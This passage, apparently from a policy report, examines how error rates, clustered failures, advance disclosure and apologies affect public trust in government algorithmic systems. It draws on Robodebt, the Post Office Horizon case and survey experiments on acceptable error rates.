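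Denial is hard to treat as a separate cause of lost trust because the harm continued while officials denied it, so part of what looks like the effect of denial is the effect of a larger failure. While ministers insisted that Robodebt worked, the department kept sending letters, so the denial led to more victims as well as more anger. If the government had stopped in January 2017, there would have been far fewer than 433,000 people to compensate. In the Netherlands, parents also kept losing money while officials disputed the early complaints.

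Denying a failure also gives people reason to doubt the institution's honesty. In January 2017 an Australian could have concluded that Centrelink had bought a bad program. By 2023 the royal commission had established that officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began, and that a minister had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. Correcting the formula would resolve a complaint about the program without restoring the trust of someone who had concluded that the department would mislead the public to protect itself.

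## How often a system can fail before trust suffers

An agency that admits its errors quickly can avoid the years of denial that prolonged Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal. But it will still make errors, and some may become news. The number of errors it can make before losing public trust depends on more than its error rate.

### Why a low error rate does not prevent a scandal

Suppose a program makes *N* decisions a year and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and each error has the same chance *p* of becoming news. The chance that any one decision leads to a public failure is *ep*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one public failure in a year is

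1 − (1 − *ep*)ᴺ

The table assumes that one error in 10,000 becomes news.

| Decisions a year | Error rate | Errors | Chance of a public failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |

Halving the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent spares 5,000 people a wrong decision, but the agency still has a 39 percent chance of a public failure. To get below 5 percent, it needs an error rate of about 0.05 percent, or one wrong decision in 2,000. The small agency in the last row is ten times as error-prone as the large one in the first row, yet much less likely to have a public failure, because it makes fewer errors in total. An agency with a 63 percent chance of a public failure each year has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through three years without one.

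The value of *p* is assumed for illustration. It should be higher for errors that do serious harm, since the victims have more reason to contact a lawyer or a reporter. Concealing an error can make it harder to find, but it also makes the story bigger if the error comes out and gives the program time to harm more people. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, a program with a million decisions and a 1 percent error rate would almost certainly have a public failure every year. It would need an error rate of about 0.005 percent to bring the yearly chance of a public failure below 5 percent.

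A failure counts as public here even if its only coverage is one story in a local newspaper. The formula gives the chance of publicity. How much trust is then lost depends on other things, such as how much good experience people have already had with the agency, as in the simple updating model.

### Scattered and clustered errors

It is reasonable to assume that individual staff make errors independently, because one caseworker misreading a payslip does not make another lose a form. If a thousand caseworkers each decide 1,000 claims a year and get 1 percent wrong, the agency makes about 10,000 errors a year, and chance alone will rarely move that total by more than 300.

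A program often repeats the same error across many cases. Suppose a program makes no errors for nine years, then wrongly rejects 10 percent of claims in the tenth because of a faulty rule. Its average error rate over the decade is the same as that of caseworkers who wrongly reject about 1 percent of claims every year, but its worst year is about ten times as bad as theirs.

| | Caseworkers | Program |
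|---|---|---|
| Average errors a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors in a typical year | About 10,000 | 0 |
| Errors in the worst year of ten | About 10,150 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a public failure, typical year | 63% | 0% |
| Chance of a public failure, worst year | 64% | Over 99.9% |

By this calculation, the program has fewer years with bad publicity, but its one bad year is far worse. The formula probably understates the difference, because people with identical complaints can find one another, share a lawyer and show a reporter that their letters match.

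In 2000 the British Post Office introduced accounting software that began to report missing money at some branches. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the Post Office assumed the people running those branches had stolen the money and made them pay the difference. More than 700 of them were prosecuted. Courts took about two decades to recognize that the software was faulty and begin overturning convictions. A careless bookkeeper could have caused trouble at one branch, but the software led to hundreds of false accusations across the country.

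In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, two participants said that mistakes by an AI could be catastrophic because they would be systematic, whereas the damage would be limited if a single radiologist missed a few cancers in a day.

### How safe machines must be compared with people

Much of the research on acceptable error rates concerns self-driving cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) introduced a method in which people judge specific risks instead of naming an acceptable rate themselves. They asked 499 people in China whether they would accept traffic risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, with some participants judging human drivers and others judging self-driving cars. The answers show how rare a risk has to be before a given share of the public, such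 as half, accepts it. Liu, Wang and Vincent extended the survey to South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. For fatal accidents, people in both countries implicitly required self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe as human drivers.

Americans also set a high standard when researchers asked them directly. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants for *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). In the first, only 11 percent were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant thought 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the third study, telling people about this bias lowered their opinion of their own driving and the standard they set for human drivers, but had no significant effect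 on the standard they set for self-driving cars.

A more recent British survey of 1,000 people in December 2024 found somewhat less resistance, as Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. The survey compared these vehicles with a "competent and careful human driver", the standard the British government has adopted for them.

| Safety of the self-driving car | Willing to use it |
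|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than the human driver | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Professionals may also be stricter with machines than with people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues surveyed radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital after an AI system there misclassified its first patient (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). On average, the staff would accept errors in 6.8 percent of cases from AI and 11.3 percent from humans.

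These answers poorly predict what people will put up with. Half of the South Koreans surveyed would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers. The actual rate was 8.5, and South Koreans still use the roads. People also often underestimate how much harm humans cause, so someone who wants a machine to be "as safe as a human" may be imagining an unrealistically safe human. In the British survey, 92 percent underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711.

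Waiting for a near-perfect machine also harms people. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect safety, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Similarly, an agency that refuses to replace error-prone staff with a better but imperfect program leaves more people with wrong decisions.

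### Errors people accept in public services

Evidence from driving applies only partly to government, because a passenger can turn down a ride. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan) is the most relevant study. It asked people whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide welfare claims, when the program was faster but wrongly rejected more people.

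Americans in a representative sample would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections in return for a decision one week sooner. On a million claims, that would mean 24,000 more people wrongly refused. British participants, who were asked about Universal Credit, would accept 5 points. People who accept this trade may still prefer a human. The British participants slightly preferred public servants even when the program was equally fast and accurate.

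Benefit claimants were also more opposed to the program than non-claimants, by almost 6 points on a 100-point scale in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept AI, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. An agency that sets its error rate by average national opinion may therefore choose a rate that claimants consider too high.

The British participants also said how each program would affect their trust in the government. Their loss of trust correlated more strongly with extra errors (about 0.4) than with differences in speed (0.2 to 0.25). This suggests that an agency cannot easily make up for wrong decisions by deciding faster.

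*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that assess borrowers, offenders, job applicants and health behavior. People expected errors in about 20 to 30 percent of cases but would accept only 5 to 7 percent. Unlike the driving studies, this survey found no consistent difference between the errors people accepted from algorithms and from human experts.

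Even a 5 to 7 percent error rate can allow more mistakes than it seems to. About 21 in 1,000 Germans default on a loan within a year. At the average error rates respondents accepted, an algorithm could catch 20 of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. Of the 78 people flagged, 74 percent would be reliable borrowers. Many respondents would probably have objected to that figure if they had seen it.

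Finns accepted far more errors in travel security. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) surveyed 1,550 people about software that checks passenger records for possible terrorists and other serious criminals. Each participant read that the software had raised between 1 and 30 false alarms among 200 travelers, then chose between catching more criminals and protecting the privacy of more innocent people. The study estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 travelers for air travel and 22 for sea travel.

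That is a false alarm rate of 13 percent for air travel. Wernick and colleagues note that even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would produce about 500,000 false alarms a year in the European Union. At 13 percent, there would be around 65 million. The 13 percent estimate may be too high, since it lies near the top of the range that participants saw. Finns also trust their police unusually strongly, and the imagined harm was small because an officer reviewed each alarm and recognized every innocent traveler.

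### False accusations and missed fraud

An agency that looks for fraud has to decide how strong its evidence must be before it accuses someone. Let *M* be the cost of missing a case of fraud, *A* the cost of a false accusation, and *q* the probability that a particular claimant has cheated. Accusing the claimant costs less on average than leaving them alone if

*q* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose a missed fraud costs $1,000. If the only cost the agency counts for a false accusation is the $250 it spends on the appeal, it will accuse anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of having cheated. Four in five people just above that threshold are honest. If the agency also counts an honest claimant's lost income and distress, for a total of $4,000, the threshold rises to 80 percent. The same software can produce very different numbers of false accusations, depending on whose costs the agency includes.

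*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever (2026)* models a related choice mathematically. An organization can deter cheats by checking more applicants or by imposing heavier penalties. Checks cost money, while heavier penalties do more harm to honest people who are wrongly flagged. An organization that does not bear that harm chooses severe penalties and little checking, whereas a planner who counts the harm checks more and punishes less. Michigan's agency resembled the organization when it charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment on findings that no person had reviewed. In the model, checking beyond a certain point only adds false accusations, and eventually honest people stop applying.

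False accusations can also be hard for an agency to notice. Knowles and colleagues argue that officials who believe fraud is common will take a long list of suspects as a sign that the program works. Missed fraud does not confirm their expectations in the same way.

The public sometimes considers a missed offender a worse error than a false accusation. Germans were less willing to let an algorithm overlook a future offender than to let it wrongly label someone as one. In credit scoring, they also accepted more false alarms about default than missed defaults. This puzzled Rebitschek and colleagues, since about 98 percent of people in Germany do not default and can only suffer from the false alarms. People who had recently been unemployed were more willing to let an algorithm wrongly judge an applicant suitable for a job, an error they might benefit from.

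People seem to resent harm from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2 percent chance of not working. The other had a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. They preferred the first, although it left them at greater risk overall. A benefits agency that drives a family into debt might provoke a similar reaction, because its purpose is to keep families out of poverty.

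How much failure people tolerate should also depend on whether the errors can be undone. An officer can clear a wrongly flagged traveler within minutes, but a branch manager who was falsely convicted cannot recover the lost years. Dong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told some British participants that claimants could ask a human to reconsider a rejection. Participants believed this, but it did not significantly change the trade-offs they would accept. One possible reason is that a claimant who wins an appeal has still spent weeks without money for rent.

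### Errors that fall on one group

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate among a minority. Suppose a program makes 10,000 errors on a million claimants, and half of those errors affect a group of 50,000. The error rate is 1 percent overall, but 10 percent for that group and about 0.5 percent for everyone else.

*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, offers evidence that people care about such patterns. In its 2019 experiment, 1,460 American adults read about a local government that used an algorithm either to judge whether a child was at risk or to decide whether a defendant could leave jail before trial. Some read only this description. Others also read that the system was biased, that officials could not tell how it reached its recommendations, or that it reduced contact with human staff. The table shows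 how much each problem lowered ratings on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Problem | Support for using the system | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

Bias did the most damage, with effects of up to a third of a standard deviation. In the last row, only the drop in support was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The order of damage was the same for liberals and conservatives, and people objected even if they did not expect the system to affect them. An agency could therefore lose trust because of whom its errors harm, even if it makes few of them. But Schiff and colleagues did not vary the error rate, so their results cannot show how much extra accuracy would make up for bias.

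### What published figures show

Few agencies publish the figures needed to compare their systems with these preferences. European law does not require governments to report the error rates of passenger screening. Dong and colleagues say Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has reported that a checking service examined 146,000 benefit claims and changed the award in 87,000. The other 59,000, or 40 percent, were checked and left unchanged. That percentage is not the error rate of a fraud detector, because some changes may have corrected innocent mistakes, and the figures do not show how many unchecked claims were wrong. *AI in Government & what happens without explainability* (Harris, 2025) cites an internal assessment which found that a British tool for detecting benefit fraud selected people from some groups more often than others.

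COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, has had more outside scrutiny. Harris quotes an analysis by the news organization ProPublica, which found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were right 61 percent of the time and its predictions of violent reoffending 20 percent of the time. Another test compared randomly chosen reoffenders with randomly chosen non-reoffenders. COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher score 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rebitschek and colleagues found that 61 percent of their respondents overestimated COMPAS's accuracy. People may tolerate such a system partly because they don't know how often it is wrong.

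The public hears about police facial recognition mainly through individual cases. Harris cites a January 2025 *Washington Post* count of at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. If police had run 100,000 searches, eight wrongful arrests would be 0.008 percent of them, but each would still involve a named person who could describe what happened.

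### Possible standards for public bodies

None of these studies identifies an error rate that is safe for every system. The rates people accepted ranged from about 5 percent to 13 percent, depending on the task and the question, and no study followed a real agency to see at what rate it lost the public's trust. A public body therefore needs a standard that does not depend on a single acceptable percentage.

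The simplest standard is that a program should do no worse than the human process it replaces. This prevents an agency from making its service less accurate to save money, but still allows a useful program that is imperfect. To apply the standard, the agency has to know how often its staff were wrong, and many agencies have never measured this. The standard also does not account for whether errors cluster or which groups they harm.

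Even a program that passes this test may not satisfy the public. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that after each dramatic crash, people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. Suppose staff make 20,000 errors a year and a new program makes 10,000, of which 6,000 are in cases that staff would have got wrong too. The program spares 14,000 people but harms 4,000 whom staff would have treated correctly. Reporters can interview those 4,000, while the people who were spared may never know that the program helped them.

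People may also penalize understandable errors. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a safety system at about 95 when it detected everyone near the track, but at about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Matching human accuracy is therefore better treated as a minimum for introducing a program than as a guarantee that the public will accept it.

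A second standard would cap the number of irreversible errors, such as wrongful imprisonment or the loss of a home. The cap would have to be a number rather than a percentage because the chance of a public failure rises with the number of errors. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming news, five a year would give an agency about a 5 percent chance of a public failure that year. The cap would lead agencies to put their most careful checks before the most harmful steps, for instance by having a person review the evidence before the agency seizes wages or refers a case for prosecution.

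A cap on serious mistakes is hard to define because the same mistake can inconvenience one person and ruin another. A claimant with savings may get through a month without benefits fairly easily, while one without savings may lose their home. Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm. A child protection agency that caps the number of children it wrongly removes from their parents may leave more children in danger, so it would need to count both kinds of error.

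The third standard, which limits how long an error can go uncorrected, deals most directly with clustering. A faulty rule that harms 2,000 people a week harms 8,000 in four weeks and 312,000 in three years. Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and the Post Office case all became much larger because the errors continued for years, so actual failures support this standard more strongly than the others.

To meet it, an agency has to look for errors before anyone complains. If a rule gives the wrong result in 10 percent of cases, a reviewer who rechecks 30 random decisions has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the rule is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer needs to recheck about 300 decisions for a similar chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every error. A reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the program, as Michigan's investigators did, could recheck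 any number of cases without finding anything wrong.

The time limit should start at the first wrong decision. If it started when the agency accepted there was a problem, officials could meet the limit by refusing to accept one, as Australian ministers refused to do for almost three years. Even a strict limit would not protect the people harmed in the first weeks, so an agency would still need separate controls on irreversible errors.

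## What telling the public in advance does to trust

An agency that corrects an error within weeks may still have to explain why it never told anyone about the program. Telling people beforehand might prepare them for mistakes and show that the agency has nothing to hide. It might also draw attention to software that few people had thought about, and so reduce trust before anything has gone wrong.

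### Opinion before a failure

Many people have no settled view of government AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how confident people in member countries were in 2025 that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The table shows the average share who rated their confidence at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Expected outcome | Confident |
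|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

For each of the six outcomes, up to about a quarter of people chose the midpoint or said they did not know. The OECD calls the 35 percent of respondents who were confident of none of the outcomes "very skeptical." But someone who chose the midpoint every time would fall into that group, so some of its members may be undecided rather than hostile.

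People who knew more about AI were more optimistic about government's use of it. Informing the public may win support, or people who already like AI may be more likely to learn about it. People who trusted their government were also more optimistic, but countries with higher trust in government were not reliably more optimistic. Norwegians usually trust their government, yet more than 40 percent had little confidence in its use of AI.

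An agency can tell the public that it uses AI, explain how the system makes decisions, publish the system's error rate, or tell people how to appeal. All four are often called transparency, but the evidence on each is different.

### Saying that AI is used

The best evidence that disclosing AI use immediately lowers trust comes from the workplace. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI for a task. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to Verdict. The tasks included communications, analytics and art, and the people who disclosed using AI included supervisors and subordinates.

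Voluntary and mandatory disclosures of AI use both lowered trust. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among those who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

*The Transparency Dilemma* attributes the loss of trust when people disclose using AI to lower perceived legitimacy, which here means whether others see their conduct as proper, not whether an institution has the right to decide. A supervisor who admits using AI to write a performance review may seem to have avoided part of the job. Few claimants expect a caseworker to add up their benefits by hand, so an agency might lose less trust by disclosing that it automated that task than by disclosing that it automated a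 judgment about whether a claimant lied.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied public services directly. Their 1,198 British participants each read three descriptions, about taxes, welfare and bail. Each description appeared at random in one of five versions. In the first, officials did the work. In the second, AI did routine parts of it and brought clear benefits. The other three repeated those benefits, and each added a paragraph about a different risk: that government would come to depend on AI, that people could not fully challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them.

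After each description, participants rated their trust in government and, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they felt that people were losing control over its decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependence | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and difficulty of challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
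| Benefits and opacity | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by 0.36 standard deviations, but it also increased the feeling of lost control by 0.25. Adding any one of the risks more than canceled the gain in trust. The feeling of lost control was then 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations higher than when officials did the work, which is a large effect. Between 66 and 71 percent of participants who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

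The gain in trust is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two trust questions was whether government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make a service more efficient. The losses may also overstate how much trust an agency would lose by giving an honest notice. The added paragraphs described serious problems, much as a critic might, whereas an agency would normally describe its safeguards in the same notice. Wuttke and colleagues did not test a version that combined a risk with a remedy.

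Their results are compatible with those of Schilke and Reimann. People may trust an individual less for admitting to using AI, yet welcome a government service that uses it to work faster. Neither set of experiments tested whether a public body loses trust when it says only that it uses AI, without mentioning benefits or risks.

### Explaining how a system works

Information has made people more favorable toward some government AI systems. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) describes British trials of chatbots for government services. People were skeptical at first, but clear information about a chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits made them more trusting and more willing to use it. In a Japanese experiment the paper cites, people trusted government chatbots more when the authorities explained the benefits, such as faster answers of more consistent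 quality.

These trials concerned what a tool was for, not how it reached a decision about a particular person. People can also ignore a chatbot's poor answer more easily than a demand for money. In their own survey of Britain and Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less supportive when decisions were complex or required discretion. The favorable results for chatbots may therefore not apply to fraud detection.

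In the British experiment, as in the earlier American one by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, trust fell when a decision could not be explained clearly. But an agency may gain less by explaining its system than it would lose by admitting that it cannot. Reviewing other research in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues note that transparency has mattered to the public much less than theory predicted. People may assume that officials can explain their decisions, and so give them little credit when they do.

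The type of system affects how much an agency can explain. Pickering and colleagues report that people often see rule-based systems as more transparent and fairer than machine learning, and accept them more readily. MiDAS followed written rules, so Michigan could have explained it in a few sentences. Publishing the wage-averaging rule might have prevented much of the damage, because an employer or a lawyer could have pointed out the flaw. Surveys of trust would not measure this benefit.

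### Publishing error rates

None of these experiments gave people an agency's actual error rate and then measured their trust in the agency. The nearest evidence is the German survey by Rebitschek and colleagues, in which people expected far more errors from algorithms than they would accept. If an agency published an error rate lower than people expected but higher than they would accept, the announcement could raise or lower trust.

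The simple updating model, with equal weights for successes and failures, suggests what a published rate might do when a failure follows.

| Believed record | Trust before | Trust after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99 successes, 1 failure | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 95 successes, 5 failures | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| 950 successes, 50 failures | 0.950 | 0.949 |

Telling the public to expect 95 percent accuracy instead of 99 barely reduces the loss of trust after a failure, which is about 0.01 either way. A longer record of performance makes much more difference. A rate from a large audit that people believe would reduce the loss to about 0.001, but an unsupported promise that the system is "95 percent accurate" might not reduce it at all.

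Publishing the figures could also change how people interpret the failure. If a reader suspects hidden errors and counts one reported failure as ten, trust in the first row would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Publishing credible figures regularly could remove that suspicion. Both predictions depend on people seeing and believing the figures before the failure.

In a related experiment in late 2021 and early 2022, Schiff and colleagues tested whether people react when an agency admits it is poorly prepared. They asked 4,198 Americans about a police body that was considering an AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for officer misconduct. Some participants also read that the police lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use it fully. This admission had no detectable effect on support or trust.

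Disclosing a weakness may harm trust more than this result suggests. Every participant had also read that researchers and nonprofit groups thought such systems might be prone to errors and violate privacy, so a further weakness may have added little to their doubts. People may also not realize how much an agency's expertise affects whether it can catch a program's mistakes. If so, an agency that discloses a shortage of staff should not treat a calm public reaction as informed consent.

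Which agency used the tool mattered more. Participants trusted a local sheriff's office to use it responsibly more than the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), by 0.27 points on a five-point scale (0.24 standard deviations). They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it. Schiff and colleagues attribute this to the sheriff's closeness to the community, but party politics probably contributed. Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by about 0.6 points, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. People could therefore react differently to the same notice depending on which agency issued it.

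### Saying how to appeal

Wuttke and colleagues showed that people react badly when they learn that an AI decision is hard to challenge. In a pre-test with 301 participants, people who read about such a decision agreed less that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state, by 0.90 points, than people who read about officials doing the work.

This evidence is about the absence of an appeal, and describing a working appeal in a notice might not have an equal and opposite effect. In Dong and colleagues' study, being able to ask a human to reconsider did not significantly change the trade-offs people would accept. None of these experiments told people how to appeal, showed them a failure and then measured their trust in the agency.

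Telling people in advance about appeals may matter more for those affected than for national opinion. If Michigan had told all claimants that a program might flag them, and where they would find the notice if it did, few survey answers would probably have changed, but some of the people who missed the appeal deadline might have protested in time.

### Openness at a debt-collection agency

*How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) examines an agency that introduced AI after automation had damaged its reputation. Revenue NSW collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales, and can order overdue debts to be taken straight from people's bank accounts. After the agency automated this step, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, although only 2 percent succeeded. The process took no account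 of whether a debtor was vulnerable. Complaints surged, and the state ombudsman concluded that removing human discretion entirely was unlawful.

In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning model to identify people likely to be vulnerable, so that the agency would not automatically take money from their accounts. The model compares each debtor with people the agency already knows to be vulnerable, using more than 20 characteristics such as age, address and the amount owed. A caseworker contacts anyone the model flags and may offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation or an education program.

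The state government later presented the system as an example of trustworthy AI. Smith and colleagues credit six approaches, including one they call "radical honesty". They contrast the case with Robodebt, which was collapsing at about the same time. The comparison suggests that a public body can win acceptance for AI even in debt collection and soon after a scandal.

The Revenue NSW case cannot show how much of that acceptance came from honesty. The agency also tested the model carefully, sought varied advice and kept human discretion. Above all, the model was meant to spare people harsh treatment, while Robodebt accused people of owing money. An error by the model would usually return a vulnerable person to the ordinary process, which would harm them but not accuse them of anything new. Smith and colleagues also chose the case because it had been well received, and they relied on interviews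 and documents rather than surveying debtors before and after the debtors learned about the model.

### Britain's public register

Britain has tried to make disclosure routine through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. Central government publishes the records on GOV.UK. They cover how and why a body uses a tool and what types of data it involves, according to a minister's February 2026 answer to the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

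The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). All government departments must follow it, as must separate public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public, the minister Feryal Clark explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The requirement does not extend to local councils, which is a significant gap because, according to Pickering and colleagues, some councils have tried algorithms for assessing benefits. Departments may also not have to record internal tools that do not significantly influence decisions.

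Counting the records would not show how complete the register is. When a member of Parliament asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government and how the government enforced the standard, the minister Ian Murray replied on February 24, 2026, that "there is no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). A register with 100 records would look the same whether departments were running 100 qualifying tools or 400.

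The gap also affects trust. Someone who finds an unrecorded tool could reasonably ask what else is missing, and the omission may look worse than if the government had never promised openness by creating a register. According to the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann's research suggests that the threat of exposure can make people comply with mandatory disclosure if an employer enforces it strictly. The government has difficulty making that threat without a full list of tools, so exposure depends largely on journalists, campaigners and members of Parliament.

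Scotland has its own register, which its ministers have made compulsory. It includes some tools that are still under development and lets the public comment on them, according to the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. People can therefore object to a tool before it affects anyone.

Neither register is backed by the kind of evidence the experiments provide. Wuttke and colleagues made participants stay on a description for at least 30 seconds, whereas most citizens will never open a register. A record that few people read should do little damage to trust in an agency. It may also do little to protect that trust later, since people who first hear of a program through a scandal may still feel that nobody told them.

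### A cost now or a larger one later

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell when people admitted using AI, but fell further when someone else exposed them. Schilke called exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned", according to the University of Arizona.

This does not mean that disclosure always costs less, because the admission is certain to have its effect and the exposure may never happen. Let *D* be the trust an agency loses by disclosing, *H* the trust it loses if someone exposes a hidden system that has not failed, and *e* the chance of such exposure. A system can also fail. Let *f* be the chance of a public failure, and *G* the extra trust the agency loses if people learn that the failed system was also secret. Disclosure then costs less on average if

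*D* < *eH* + *fG*

Suppose that disclosing the use of an AI system lowers trust by 4 points and being exposed for concealing it lowers trust by 12, with a 20 percent chance of exposure and a 10 percent chance of failure. The expected loss from exposure alone is 2.4 points, so disclosure preserves more trust only if secrecy would add more than 16 points to the damage from a failure. But the chance of exposure grows the longer a system runs. At 5 percent a year, it reaches about 40 percent over ten years. The expected loss from exposure is then 4.8 points, which is enough to justify disclosure even if secrecy made a failure no worse.

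These numbers are invented, and evidence supports only part of the formula. Schilke and Reimann found that *H* is larger than *D* for individuals at work, but they did not study public agencies. None of the experiments measured *G*, which matters most after a scandal. Openness was important in the nuclear plant experiment, which gives some reason to think *G* is large, but openness during an incident is not the same as disclosure beforehand.

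Four groups of participants would be enough for a first test. Two would read about a benefits program when an agency introduced it, and two would hear nothing. Some weeks later, one group from each pair would read that the program had wrongly accused people of fraud, and then all four groups would rate their trust in the agency. The difference in trust between the two groups that did not read about the failure would estimate *D*. If the failure lowered trust less among participants who already knew about the program, the size of that difference would estimate *G*. Repeating the test separately with a bare announcement, an explanation, an error rate and an appeal notice would show which of them, if any, protects trust in the agency.

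*D* may also change. According to the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. If it does, an agency that waits could lose less trust when it discloses, but its use of AI could be exposed in the meantime.

A benefits agency is also less free to keep quiet about using AI than an employee who used it to draft a report, as the Michigan claimants' lawsuit over lack of notice showed. Even if a notice somewhat reduces trust in the agency, people the agency accuses need to know the grounds for the accusation and how to answer it.

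## What works after a failure is known

Most research on trust repair is about what people say after a failure. Much less is about what they do, such as stopping a faulty program or returning money, although victims of a government error mainly need action.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

An apology admits guilt, which lowers trust, but it also promises better conduct, which may raise it. A denial may clear the accused, but it gives no reason to expect improvement if people remain suspicious. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argued in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that the better response depends on whether people see a failure of competence (a lack of skill or knowledge) or of integrity (a breach of principles they care about).

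People weigh successes and failures differently when they judge competence than when they judge honesty. They tend to give a success more weight than a failure when judging competence, because a skilled worker can have a bad day but an unskilled one cannot produce excellent work. When judging honesty, they tend to give a dishonest act more weight than an honest one, because they assume that an honest person never steals, while even a thief behaves honestly much of the time, especially under supervision. An admission of incompetence therefore does limited damage, and later success can disprove it, but an admission of dishonesty confirms a trait that later good conduct can hardly disprove.

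To test this, the researchers asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a job interview in which the recruiter said the applicant had reportedly filed a return that understated a client's income. In some versions she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in others she had understated the income on purpose. She then either apologized, taking responsibility and promising it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

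When students judged a job applicant accused of an error, an apology generally worked better than a denial if the alleged error came from ignorance, and a denial worked better if it was deliberate. This pattern appeared in how honest she seemed, whether students would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in ratings of her competence or in students' general willingness to take a risk on her.

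Neither response fully restored trust. Ratings were well above those a separate group of 71 students gave right after hearing the accusation, but generally below the ratings that group gave before it.

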